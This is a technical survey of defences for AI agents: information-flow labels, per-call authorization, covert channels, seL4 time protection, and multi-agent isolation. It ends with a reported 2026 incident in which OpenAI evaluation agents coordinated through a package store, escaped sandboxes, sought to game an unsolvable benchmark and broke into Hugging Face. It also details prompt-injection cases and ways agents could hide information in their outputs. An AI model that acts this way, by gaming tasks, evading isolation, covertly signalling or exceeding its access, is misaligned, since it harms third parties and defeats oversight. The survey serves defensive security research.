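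μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

For example, suppose that with an honest email the agent pays an invoice with probability 0.6 and holds it with probability 0.4. With a hostile email, it pays with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The theorem allows this because ω can be 0.6 for paying and 0.4 for holding. But if the hostile email led to payment with probability 0.9 and a hold with probability 0.1, ω would need to be at least 0.9 for paying and 0.4 for holding. These add up to 1.3, so the theorem rules this out. A hostile email may therefore stop a run, but it can't turn a hold into a payment. If every run finishes, the probabilities must be the same for both emails.

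A second theorem shows that when a program endorses untrusted data, it loses the guarantee about trust for that data, but secrets stay protected no matter how much it endorses. For example, relabelling an account number as trusted cannot also release the merger papers.

The proof checker Lean has verified both theorems. It has also verified that the interpreter, the program that calls the model, follows the calculus. Garby and colleagues believe the interpreter is the first agent scaffold of this kind. The trusted computing base still includes Lean, the code that sends prompts over the network, and the library of tools. The library's developer has to label each source of data correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action.

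Their test agent, Randori, writes a plan and practises it against simulated tools before using the real ones. Otherwise, an error message from a real tool could make the conversation untrusted, which would make every later version of the plan untrusted too. Randori may also include endorsements in the plan, which it writes before it sees any outside data. Practising the plan requires extra calls to the model.

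On the same banking tasks, with label checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs (75%) with both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.7-plus, and 31 (65%) with MiMo-v2.5. The attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 runs under attack. Without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but completed runs fell to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

This is roughly twice what CaMeL achieved with its policies on, but the comparison favours Randori, which enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data. The margins of error are also around 20 percentage points either way because there were only 16 different tasks.

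### Checking the call itself

The last design leaves the model free to read anything and checks the finished tool call. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls the problem authority laundering, where text that should serve only as evidence ends up choosing a recipient or marking a request as approved. His system, CXI, requires three kinds of authorization for each call. In the invoice company, they would work like this:

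- Fields: the payment's account number must come from an authorized source, such as the supplier list. A small trusted program can check the invoice number in the email and release it for the payment reference, but for no other field.
- Effects: some arguments, such as a change to source code or a database command, are instructions to another program. CXI authorizes the exact change that the other program would make.
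- The call itself: a single-use permission covers one payment. An email that says "the transfer failed, please send it again" can't cause a second one.

All three refer to a digest of the same complete action, so any later edit to the action invalidates them. CXI also accounts for influence as well as where the characters came from. If an email led the model to choose a tool, the choice counts as untrusted even if the tool's name came from the company's own list.

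With open models, CXI can limit this influence directly. The software running the model blocks its attention to untrusted text while the model writes a protected field. Hosted models don't allow this, so CXI uses something closer to Willison's pattern. One call reads the untrusted text, and another writes the field from approved inputs only.

Agents under CXI safely completed 231 of 400 coding tasks (58%), and no unauthorized field, effect or call got through. Of the rest, 73 produced output that the software couldn't parse, 61 lacked authorization for the change, and 35 ran but didn't solve the task. On AgentDojo, 199 of 720 runs were completed safely (28%), but that figure combines six test conditions, so it isn't the success rate of CXI alone. CXI executed 204 calls there, none of them unauthorized.

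Blocking attention took only about 0.16 milliseconds per case. With hosted models, each AgentDojo request took between 9 and 15 seconds because reading and writing used separate calls. Writing the policies took more effort, because somebody had to classify 149 fields for 24 kinds of action and decide how to check them. The first audit found 18 mistakes, nine of them serious, such as approval expressed in ordinary language. Santos-Grueiro fixed these, but a company that writes its own policies should expect to make similar mistakes.

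### When the next step depends on the email

All these designs work best when the user's request determines the steps. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must read untrusted data to decide what to do next. It had to do so in 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

Limiting a quarantined model to a few possible answers helps with some of these. If the model sorts incoming mail into invoices, reminders, credit notes and everything else, a hostile email can influence only which of four prepared steps comes next, which amounts to two bits of influence. The email could still do harm if one of those steps is harmful at the wrong moment. FIDES had this feature switched off in its evaluation, so its results don't show how well the feature works.

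Small answers don't help when the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan endorsed the file because the task required it. Refusing all endorsement would have blocked the attack, but also the same task with an unaltered file. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from their threat model.

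With CaMeL's policies off, a request to follow a file's instructions also defeated the separation between the models. The planning model wrote a plan with a branch for each tool, which then carried out whatever instructions the file contained. The two-model pattern assumes that the plan fixes the actions in advance, but here the file's contents determined them. The invoice company can reduce this risk by making narrower requests. An email has much less influence over what happens when the request is "Pay this invoice to the account on our list" than when it is "do what the supplier asks".

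### Labels that spread

Because a result takes the most restrictive label of its inputs, restrictive labels tend to spread until an agent can do very little. The clearest example is the ordinary agent with labels, which completed 93% of the Slack tasks without checks and 20% with them. The spread is sometimes avoidable. In one Slack task, the whole conversation became untrusted because the model read a list of channels it didn't need.

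Better models should make fewer mistakes like that. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. But a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. CaMeL's 38% with GPT-5.2 suggests that strict policies still prevent many tasks from being completed, even with a much newer model. Garby and colleagues report a similar pattern for TypeGuard, a system built in Haskell. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks require data flows that no secure policy would permit.

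Companies can limit the spread by labelling individual fields instead of whole messages, and by keeping untrusted text in variables. Costa and colleagues also mention relabelling a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, because it would then depend on a classifier that an attacker may be able to fool.

### Users who approve every exception

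When a policy blocks a useful action, the system can ask the user to approve it. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" on such requests as fast as possible, and Anthropic later observed a similar loss of attention among Claude Code users.

Labels can reduce how often an agent asks for approval, because a call that satisfies the policy doesn't need it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19.

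Their own agent, Prudentia, runs on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and policies so it can look for a plan that won't need approval. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 37. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. These models are also older, and the count assumes that users approve every legitimate request and stop every attack.

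In 84 tests on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks, since the planted text couldn't distract it. But the tasks involved only posting a comment or voting for a post, so the planning model never had to read what other people had written.

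Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email lists ten things to do, and one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This should reduce fatigue, but each answer matters more because it also covers any item in the email that the user overlooks. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for secrets, because whether to release a secret depends on who will receive it. They also warn that an attacker may try to influence what the approval prompt displays, and leave the design of safer prompts to future work.

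### A planner with aims of its own

Trust labels record whether outsiders could have influenced an action, so they can miss harmful actions that originate with a misaligned planning model. In CaMeLoT, a value written directly into the plan counts as trusted, because the plan comes from the user's request. A misaligned planner could divert a payment by writing an account number of its own choice into the plan, and a policy that only required the account to be trusted would accept it.

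The designs differ in what they assume about the planning model, and therefore in what survives if it is misaligned:

| Design | Assumption about the planning model | What still holds if it is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Honest; no soundness theorem | Policies that check actual values or permitted readers |
| FIDES | Honest, although the proof requires only that the same input always produces the same reply | Checks on who may read outgoing data, where the policy always applies them |
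| LLMbda | Any distribution of replies | Secrecy, even if the plan endorses data freely |
| LACUNA | Any model, including a hostile one | Limits on the tools and data available to its code |
| CXI | Its proposals need authorization, but attackers don't control its weights | Authorization for each protected value, effect and call |

Security here depends on policies as much as on theorems. Prudentia's policy lets an agent send data to anyone if it decided to do so before reading untrusted text. This is reasonable when the planner is honest, because the user presumably wanted the message sent. A misaligned planner could use the same exception to send the supplier list to a stranger.

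The LLMbda theorems don't assume that the model is honest. Garby and colleagues write that if a plan contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised model has no authority beyond what the tool library allows. However, the theorem about trust compares runs with different untrusted inputs, so a model that always pays the wrong account, whatever the email contains, satisfies it. The guarantee about secrets is more useful against a misaligned planner. It prevents the planner from sending data labelled secret through a tool that accepts only public data, though the planner might still reveal something by whether a run finishes.

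Zhao and colleagues also allow for a hostile model, since LACUNA's compiler applies the same checks whatever the model's reasons for writing the code.

CXI goes further by requiring separate authorization for each protected value, which limits how the model may use a permitted tool. CXI would reject an account number the model invented, even if the model had never read a hostile email. This protection depends on correct policies and on every payment passing through the check. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that an authorized action will be good.

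## Covert channels

A covert channel is a path that can carry information even though nobody designed it for communication. For example, whether an agent's run finishes can reveal a secret. Even strict isolation usually leaves a few covert channels, because components on one machine share hardware and most of them have to produce some output.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the data goes nowhere else. The customer can point to faulty output when the program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

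Capabilities can block the obvious leaks on Lampson's list, such as a PDF converter saving the invoice company's bank details in a file for its vendor. Others are subtler. If the vendor charges by use, the bill can encode data. If the operating system stops programs from writing to a file while another is reading it, a program can signal one bit by reading or not reading, because other programs can find out whether the file is in use. A program can also signal by varying its demands on the machine, which affect how fast other programs run. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through such a channel as long as the effect isn't zero, though it may take a very long time.

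He sorted these paths into three groups:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system maintains that the confined program can change and an outside program can read, including file locks.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the system's speed.

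Later writers instead call both storage channels and timing channels covert, and treat messages hidden in legitimate output as a separate subject. In this usage, a timing channel is one whose receiver has to measure time. The serial numbers that showed one invoice reader how busy the other was are a storage channel, because reading them doesn't require a clock. The distinction is not sharp, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1991 argument that it describes how someone exploits a channel more than what the channel is.

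Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid a confined program to call any other program, which he admitted was impractical. He also proposed masking, where the customer determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Customers can even determine their own bills, as they do with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the total, and the vendor can refuse the order. For covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's use of the machine match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Because this could waste substantial computing resources, Lampson suggested instead limiting how much the channels can carry if the customer can accept some leakage.

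### Senders, victims and shared folders

A covert channel in the strict sense needs a cooperating sender, such as a converter its vendor has rigged. In a side channel, the sender is a victim that leaks information just by doing its work. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, reproduced a known case in which a program on one processor core extracted information about a decryption key from the cache activity of an uncompromised encryption program on another core. A cooperating sender can transmit information faster than a victim leaks it, so a defender who limits what a cooperating sender can transmit also limits what a victim can leak through the same mechanism.

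A misaligned or hijacked component could be a cooperating sender in a covert channel. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed that an attacker can also make fragments of a benign program act as the sender.

Two agents that can both write to a log can leave each other messages there. Unlike a covert channel, though, the log exists to hold data and the operating system checks every access to it, so an administrator can fix the problem by changing the permissions. A covert channel is harder to remove. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes it as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there may be no bug to fix. Covert channels become important only after more obvious routes are closed. The same paper points out that a malicious user who is cleared to read secret data doesn't need a covert channel to compromise it, and an agent with unrestricted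 internet access doesn't need one either.

### Why the kernel proof doesn't cover the cache

seL4's confidentiality theorem covers only the channels between security domains that its model includes, and the model leaves out the processor's caches.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. It affects how long a program takes but not the results it computes, so the description of the processor that programmers and the seL4 proofs use can leave it out. If the merger lawyers' reader works through a long document during its turn on the processor, its data displaces the ordinary reader's data from the cache, and the ordinary reader then briefly runs more slowly. The ordinary reader's memory contains exactly what the theorem requires, but with a clock the ordinary reader could work out that the other reader had been busy. Branch predictors, which predict which path a program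 will take next, keep similar traces of past activity.

Adding the cache to the model would be hard. Buckley and colleagues explain that manufacturers deliberately leave such details unspecified so they can improve their designs, and that a complete model would be too complex to reason about. In 2013, Murray and colleagues thought the best anyone could do on ordinary hardware was to slow timing channels by an amount that depended on the risk.

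### Time protection

Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems should provide time protection alongside memory protection. Any hardware that two security domains could share must either be divided between them or be reset before it changes hands. Their version of seL4 does this in several ways:

- When the processor switches domains, the kernel clears the small caches and predictors inside the core.
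- The kernel divides the larger caches between domains, because clearing them takes too long and other cores may be using them.
- Each domain has its own copy of the kernel's code and most of its data. The kernel reads the little that remains shared in a fixed way.
- Clearing a cache takes longer when it holds more modified data, so the kernel always waits until the worst-case time has passed.
- Devices that belong to one domain can't interrupt another.

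To divide a cache, the kernel chooses which pages of memory each domain receives. The number of separate parts, called colours, is

n = S / (wP)

where S is the size of the cache, P is the size of a page, and w is the number of places where the cache can put any given piece of data. The second-level cache on the Intel processor in the experiments had S = 256 KiB and w = 8. With 4 KiB pages, that makes 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The first-level data cache had S = 32 KiB and the same w, which makes only one colour, so the kernel has to clear it instead.

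Ge and colleagues measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits that a receiver learns from each use:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here X is what the sender transmits and Y is the time the receiver observes. If the two are unrelated, the result is zero. Random variation can make it look slightly larger, so the researchers also shuffled their data to find out how large a value noise alone could produce. These are some of the results on the Intel processor, in thousandths of a bit per use:

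| Shared hardware | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Address-translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues suspected the prefetcher, a circuit that loads data it predicts a program will need, and switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4. On the Arm processor, every channel of this kind fell to noise level.

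Each domain needed its own copy of the kernel. When the caches were divided only between user programs, a test channel through the shared kernel carried 395 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in under a second. Separate kernels reduced the channel to 0.0006 bits per use.

The protection adds fairly little overhead. On the Intel processor, switching domains took about 30 microseconds, up from less than one, which is 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn. Two benchmark programs slowed down by 0.1% and 5.5% when they had half the cache, and by 0.1% and 0.4% when they had three quarters. Some programs on Arm ran faster because the other domain could no longer displace their cached data.

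These results apply to domains that take turns running. Two domains running at the same time on different cores can still affect each other through their shared connection to memory, which Ge and colleagues left out of scope. For public clouds, they aimed to stop only side channels, because a cooperating sender inside a customer's virtual machine can usually leak data more easily by contacting the outside world directly.

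### Processors that can forget

The remaining leak was a hardware problem. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no instructions for resetting many parts of a core, and that x86 couldn't clear the first-level cache without also clearing every larger one.

Researchers have since added the missing hardware support to open RISC-V processor designs. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) introduced an instruction called fence.t, which clears all state in the core that programs can't access directly and takes the same time regardless of what ran before. It slowed programs by about 2%.

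Fast processor cores execute instructions out of order and keep a table of where each of the program's values currently is. Leaving the table in place could leak information, but clearing it would lose the values. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) had the kernel save the values to memory, clear the core and load them back. This required only one new instruction on OpenC910, a commercial RISC-V design. They found no remaining leak in tests of both first-level caches and a branch predictor, and benchmark programs ran 1.0% slower on average.

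The tests ran on programmable chips, not on production processors. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, a RISC-V task group is considering the instruction for the standard. For now, a company that rents ordinary cloud servers probably could not use it.

### How far the proof has come

In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) suggested a way to prove claims about timing without knowing how long every instruction takes. If all shared hardware is either divided among domains or reset, the main thing left to prove is that each domain uses only its own part, which is a question about storage.

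Buckley and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem. No information passes between domains through the timing of the modelled hardware if the model of the kernel records every memory address the kernel might touch, those addresses always lie in the current domain's part, and the hardware resets and waits as required. Because the model can list more addresses than the kernel uses, the proof doesn't need the exact order of memory accesses, which nobody outside the manufacturer can predict.

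The attempt also exposed a weakness in the 2018 design, in which the kernel read its shared data into the cache during each switch to put the cache in a known state. Measurements had not settled whether this worked. Trying to state the assumption precisely led Buckley and colleagues to conclude that no series of ordinary reads can guarantee a known state unless it is known how the cache chooses what to discard.

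The remaining step, showing that seL4 satisfies the theorem's conditions, has been slow. The project was on hold until new funding arrived in January 2025. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reported that the original plan had failed. That plan changed the kernel's specification in more than 125 places and broke hundreds of existing proofs that relied on nothing changing there. The new plan is to use a fixed set of permitted addresses for each domain and prove that the kernel's references never point outside it. The proof for the abstract specification is in progress. For the C code, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel and argued that it would extend to the rest.

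Even the finished proof would cover only domains that share a single core and never communicate, but the invoice reader has to send records to the checker. If the two share a region of memory, the checker affects the cache when it reads a record, and the invoice reader can detect the effect, so some information flows backwards along a one-way channel. Copying each record between separate regions prevents this, but Sison reports an overhead of about 19–34% per page. The group is now trying a RISC-V cache whose parts the kernel can reset individually, but has not yet verified this kind of communication.

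### How much a narrow channel can carry

If a channel can't be closed, Lampson's cheaper alternative is to limit it. The capacity of a channel is the most information per use that any way of encoding the data can get through it:

C = max I(X; Y), taken over all probability distributions of X

If the receiver can distinguish at most N different signals, the channel's capacity C is at most log₂ N bits per use. With r uses a minute, the channel carries at most r log₂ N bits a minute.

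Suppose a component holds a 256-bit key, and its only output is one of eight approved replies each minute. It can transmit at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits a minute, so sending the whole key takes at least 256 / 3 minutes, or about 85. A cleverer code can't beat this, because the bound already allows for the best one. But the bound is only correct if N counts everything the receiver can observe:

| What the receiver can distinguish | Most bits per minute | Least time for 256 bits |
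|---|---|---|
| Eight replies | 3 | 85 minutes |
| Eight replies, or no reply | 3.2 | 81 minutes |
| Eight replies, each in one of four quarter-minutes | 5 | 51 minutes |
| Eight replies from each of ten components that know the key | 30 | 9 minutes |

A defender can compare these times with how long a secret stays useful. If the company replaces the key every half hour, a channel of 3 bits a minute can reveal at most 90 bits of any one key, and an attacker would have to guess the other 166. The same limit protects shorter secrets less. A ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits, which the channel can leak in 12 replies.

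### When one bit is enough

A channel's capacity, the amount of information it can carry, does not measure how much harm a message can do. An invoice checker that can return only "approve" or "refuse" sends one bit per invoice, which is far too little to leak a supplier list in an afternoon. But a single wrong "approve" can send a large payment to a fraudster, and one bit is enough to reveal whether a merger is going ahead.

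An average leakage rate can make a damaging leak look small. Suppose a hijacked reader can delay its daily report slightly, and does so only on the day the merger is signed. If the chance of signing on any given day is one in a thousand, the receiver learns about 0.011 bits a day on average, close to the 0.0096 bits that Buckley and colleagues measured for a leak through a shared kernel. Yet the delay still reveals the signing on the day it happens. The channel's capacity is one bit a day, because capacity assumes that the sender makes the best use of the channel. Capacity is therefore the safer number for a defender to use, though even a small capacity guarantees little protection when the secret is a yes or a no.

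Limiting the rate of a covert channel protects long secrets, such as keys and customer databases, but someone still has to check any decision that a single bit can change.

### Agents that write

Agents have already communicated through channels not meant for communication, in one case by using a shared package service as a message board. They are also harder to confine than a PDF converter, because their permitted output is often free text. There are usually many good ways to summarise an invoice, and an agent can encode information in its choice among them without making the summary worse.

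If an invoice record has a 100-character comment field and each character is one of 64, this legitimate channel can carry up to 100 × log₂ 64 = 600 bits per record, enough for two 256-bit keys. Text that has to look natural would carry less, but how much less depends on how closely the receiver or a monitor reads it, so a cautious defender shouldn't count on the reduction.

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which agents submit structured requests instead of opening files and connections themselves. One trusted component checks each request against a declared task, and another, the gateway, carries it out. They accept that this can't eliminate covert channels, and list four that remain. An agent can still encode information in the time between requests, the length of its output, whether it makes a request at all, and which of several acceptable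 answers it gives.

Their countermeasures aim to make the remaining channels slow and easier to monitor. Each has a cost:

| Countermeasure | What an agent can still vary | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send requests in batches at fixed times | Which batch a request joins | Delay |
| Pad output to fixed-size blocks | The number of blocks | Extra data to send and store |
| Require fixed forms, lists of values or templates | The choice among permitted values | No room for anything unexpected |
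| Limit the rate and total amount of output | Anything within the limit | Less work done in a day |

How much the delay matters depends heavily on the job. Sending the invoice reader's records once an hour would hardly matter when suppliers allow 30 days for payment. A coding agent that makes 200 tool calls one after another would need at least 200 minutes if calls were released only once a minute, and a programmer would probably switch the feature off. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also expect their extra checks to make each request slower than an ordinary system call, and say that handling requests in fixed time windows may add to the delay.

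Padding messages to a whole number of blocks still reveals how many blocks each one takes up. If a message can take up between one and eight blocks, its length carries up to 3 bits. Making every message eight blocks long would remove them, but most of the data sent would be padding. The company could also have the gateway send a dummy record whenever there was no real one, to hide whether the reader had anything to report. This is much like the pointless disk activity that Lampson suggested in 1973.

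Fixed forms restrict language the most, and they suit invoices well. If the reader may only choose a supplier from a list of 500, that field carries at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, however the model behaves. Masking can reduce a field's capacity further. If ordinary code in the checker works out the expected amount from the purchase order and rejects any other, the reader can't use the amount to send a message, except by causing a rejection. But a supplier's explanation that half the delivery arrived damaged doesn't fit the form. Either a person has to read it, or the form needs a comment field, which widens the channel again.

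*AgenticOS* is a concept paper without measurements. It aims to reduce the channels until they are difficult to exploit in practice, but gives no limit in bits. An operator would have to work out a limit for each secret, as in the example of the 256-bit key, and count every output the agent has toward it. The largest output may be the connection to a hosted model, which padding the reader's records would not limit.

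## Teams of isolated agents that share services and pass on work

In the invoice pipeline, a supplier's words can affect a payment two steps later, even though no agent both opens suppliers' email and makes payments, because each agent passes text to the next. Each agent looks safe when considered alone, but isolating them individually doesn't determine what they can do together.

### The Rule of Two

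Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for a single agent. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs a way to get an instruction in, data worth taking, and a way to get the data out. A new session starts with an empty context, so text from the old one cannot influence the agent. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its means of communication before it opens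 internal systems.

Each invoice agent seems to pass:

| | A: outside text | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: changes or sends something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Suppliers' email | The rest of the mailbox | No |
| Checker | No | Orders and supplier list | Approves invoices |
| Payer | No | The bank | Makes payments |
| Whole team | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries marked "No" are generous, because the agents pass only if the record isn't counted for either the reader or the checker. The reader sends something when it files the record, and the checker processes outside text because the record came from an email. Under information-flow control, the record would still carry the email's untrusted label when it reached the checker.

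Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves requests without reading them. The rule also does little about misalignment, because it permits an agent to have both properties B and C, and a misaligned payment agent with those two can send money to the wrong account without reading any outside text.

### Checking a team before it starts

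Alhindi extended the rule to the whole accounts-payable team that he built on seL4. Because the team's structure is fixed, a program can work out in advance who can influence whom. It proceeds in three steps:

1. For each agent a, the program lists F(a), the functions that a can call. A function has the label U if it returns untrusted text, P if it returns private data, and C if it changes or sends something.
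2. The program draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to memory that the second reads, or to a tool that the second reads from.
3. It follows the arrows from every agent with a U function to find R(U), the agents that untrusted text can reach. It finds R(P) for private data in the same way.

The team breaks the rule if

∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) carries C

In other words, the program looks for an agent that can act and that both outsiders' text and private data can reach. It found four:

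| Agent | What it can do | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read suppliers' email (U) | Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Invoice | Read records (P), write to the ledger (C) | Keeps | Breaks |
| Coordinator | Read the bank's status (P), change payees, stop agents, write to the ledger (C) | Keeps | Breaks |
| Approval | Read records (P), approve payments, write to the ledger (C) | Keeps | Breaks |
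| Payment | Read the bank's status (P), pay, write to the ledger (C) | Keeps | Breaks |

Email text passes from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator through links for handing over work. It also reaches the approval and payment agents through the ledger, where the invoice agent leaves notes that both can read. A developer who drew only the links between agents would miss this second route.

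To test whether text travels this way, Alhindi put a malicious email in the mailbox. It came from a supplier's usual address and contained a genuine invoice, along with an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account on file. He ran the team 40 times with gpt-4o-mini. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. No payment went to the wrong account, because the approval agent had already approved each invoice with the old one, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

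Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an extractor, an ordinary program that reads each email and returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. The team's structure, which kept the note from every model, is better evidence that the change works than the number of runs, since 40 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent.

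That conclusion depends on the extractor passing on only checked fields, so the extractor belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB). If the supplier field accepted any text, a sender could write an instruction there, and the graph would still show the team as safe. The extractor also discards genuine notices that a supplier has changed banks, so a person has to handle those. It wouldn't suit a team that summarises customers' complaints, because that team needs the text itself. For that case, Alhindi suggests cutting the links that carry the text, or making sure that no agent exposed to it can both see private data and act.

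If a coding agent starts helpers as it works, the company has to update the analysis with each change. The analysis can also cover only what the company controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. If a supplier's own agent writes the invoices, the company can't inspect that agent's links and has to treat everything the agent sends as untrusted.

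### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its products' safeguards so that they wouldn't mask what the models could do. Each agent ran in its own container without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. To install software, they could contact Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. Thousands of agents shared this store as their main route out, and many of their containers used the same credential for it.

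The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, 2026:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | An agent with an impossible task left a file in the store. Another left a note asking for a missing file, and others found it and added their own | |
| May 26 | Agents used the store to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
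| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator rights over the store and scanned the network | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy activity put the store out of service | Responders found the takeover, removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the store. Testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
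| July 10–13 | Agents shared 14 exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and broke into its production systems | |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, trace the intrusion to its own agents and disclose this |

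Agents could use the store to leave things for one another, although OpenAI had treated it as a source of packages. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from the research group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the store isn't designed to keep its users apart. Agents could create folders with only the permissions for installing packages, and they wrote their July messages in the folders' names. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

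No outsider had planted an instruction, so this was misalignment, not prompt injection. Many of the agents had a task that could not be solved as set, and they looked for ways to cheat instead. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents believed that the program checked how they had obtained an answer, but it didn't.

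The board made the agents far more dangerous than the same number would have been in isolation. METR found that the group reached results no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk. A sandbox designer who correctly estimated what one agent could do in a day would therefore still have underestimated the attack.

### The warnings

OpenAI had three chances to stop this before July 8. In late May, a team noticed the message board and saw that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. On June 27, responders worked out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into the network. By July 5, they had evidence that somebody had taken over the store.

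In July, the responders blocked the flaw behind the administrator rights, removed a credential, and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board. But the leaders in charge didn't know what the board meant, so the rebuilt store still connected all the agents to each other. A new board appeared the day after testing resumed. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

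Even the final discovery depended partly on luck. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to have some stolen credentials revoked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because its own systems had been broken into, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

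### What a verified kernel would have changed

Some of the failures were in software that a verified kernel could replace, but the most important ones were not:

| Failure | Assumption that broke | Would a verified kernel have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages through the store | The store carries packages to its users and nothing between them | No, because every agent was allowed to use the store |
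| Agents reached the internet through the store | The store contacts only package sources | No, because the store had legitimate network access and misused it |
| Agents became administrators of the store | The store grants those rights only to administrators | No, because the store manages its own accounts |
| On July 9, agents gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox | Code in the sandbox can't control the machine beneath it | Probably, depending on the flaw |
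| On July 19, agents escaped from the store's container through a known Linux flaw | The host's kernel has no flaw that an agent can exploit | Yes, in a configuration that the proofs cover |
| Agents spread through the cluster using accounts with excessive rights | Each account has only the rights its job requires | No, because a kernel enforces the permissions it is given |

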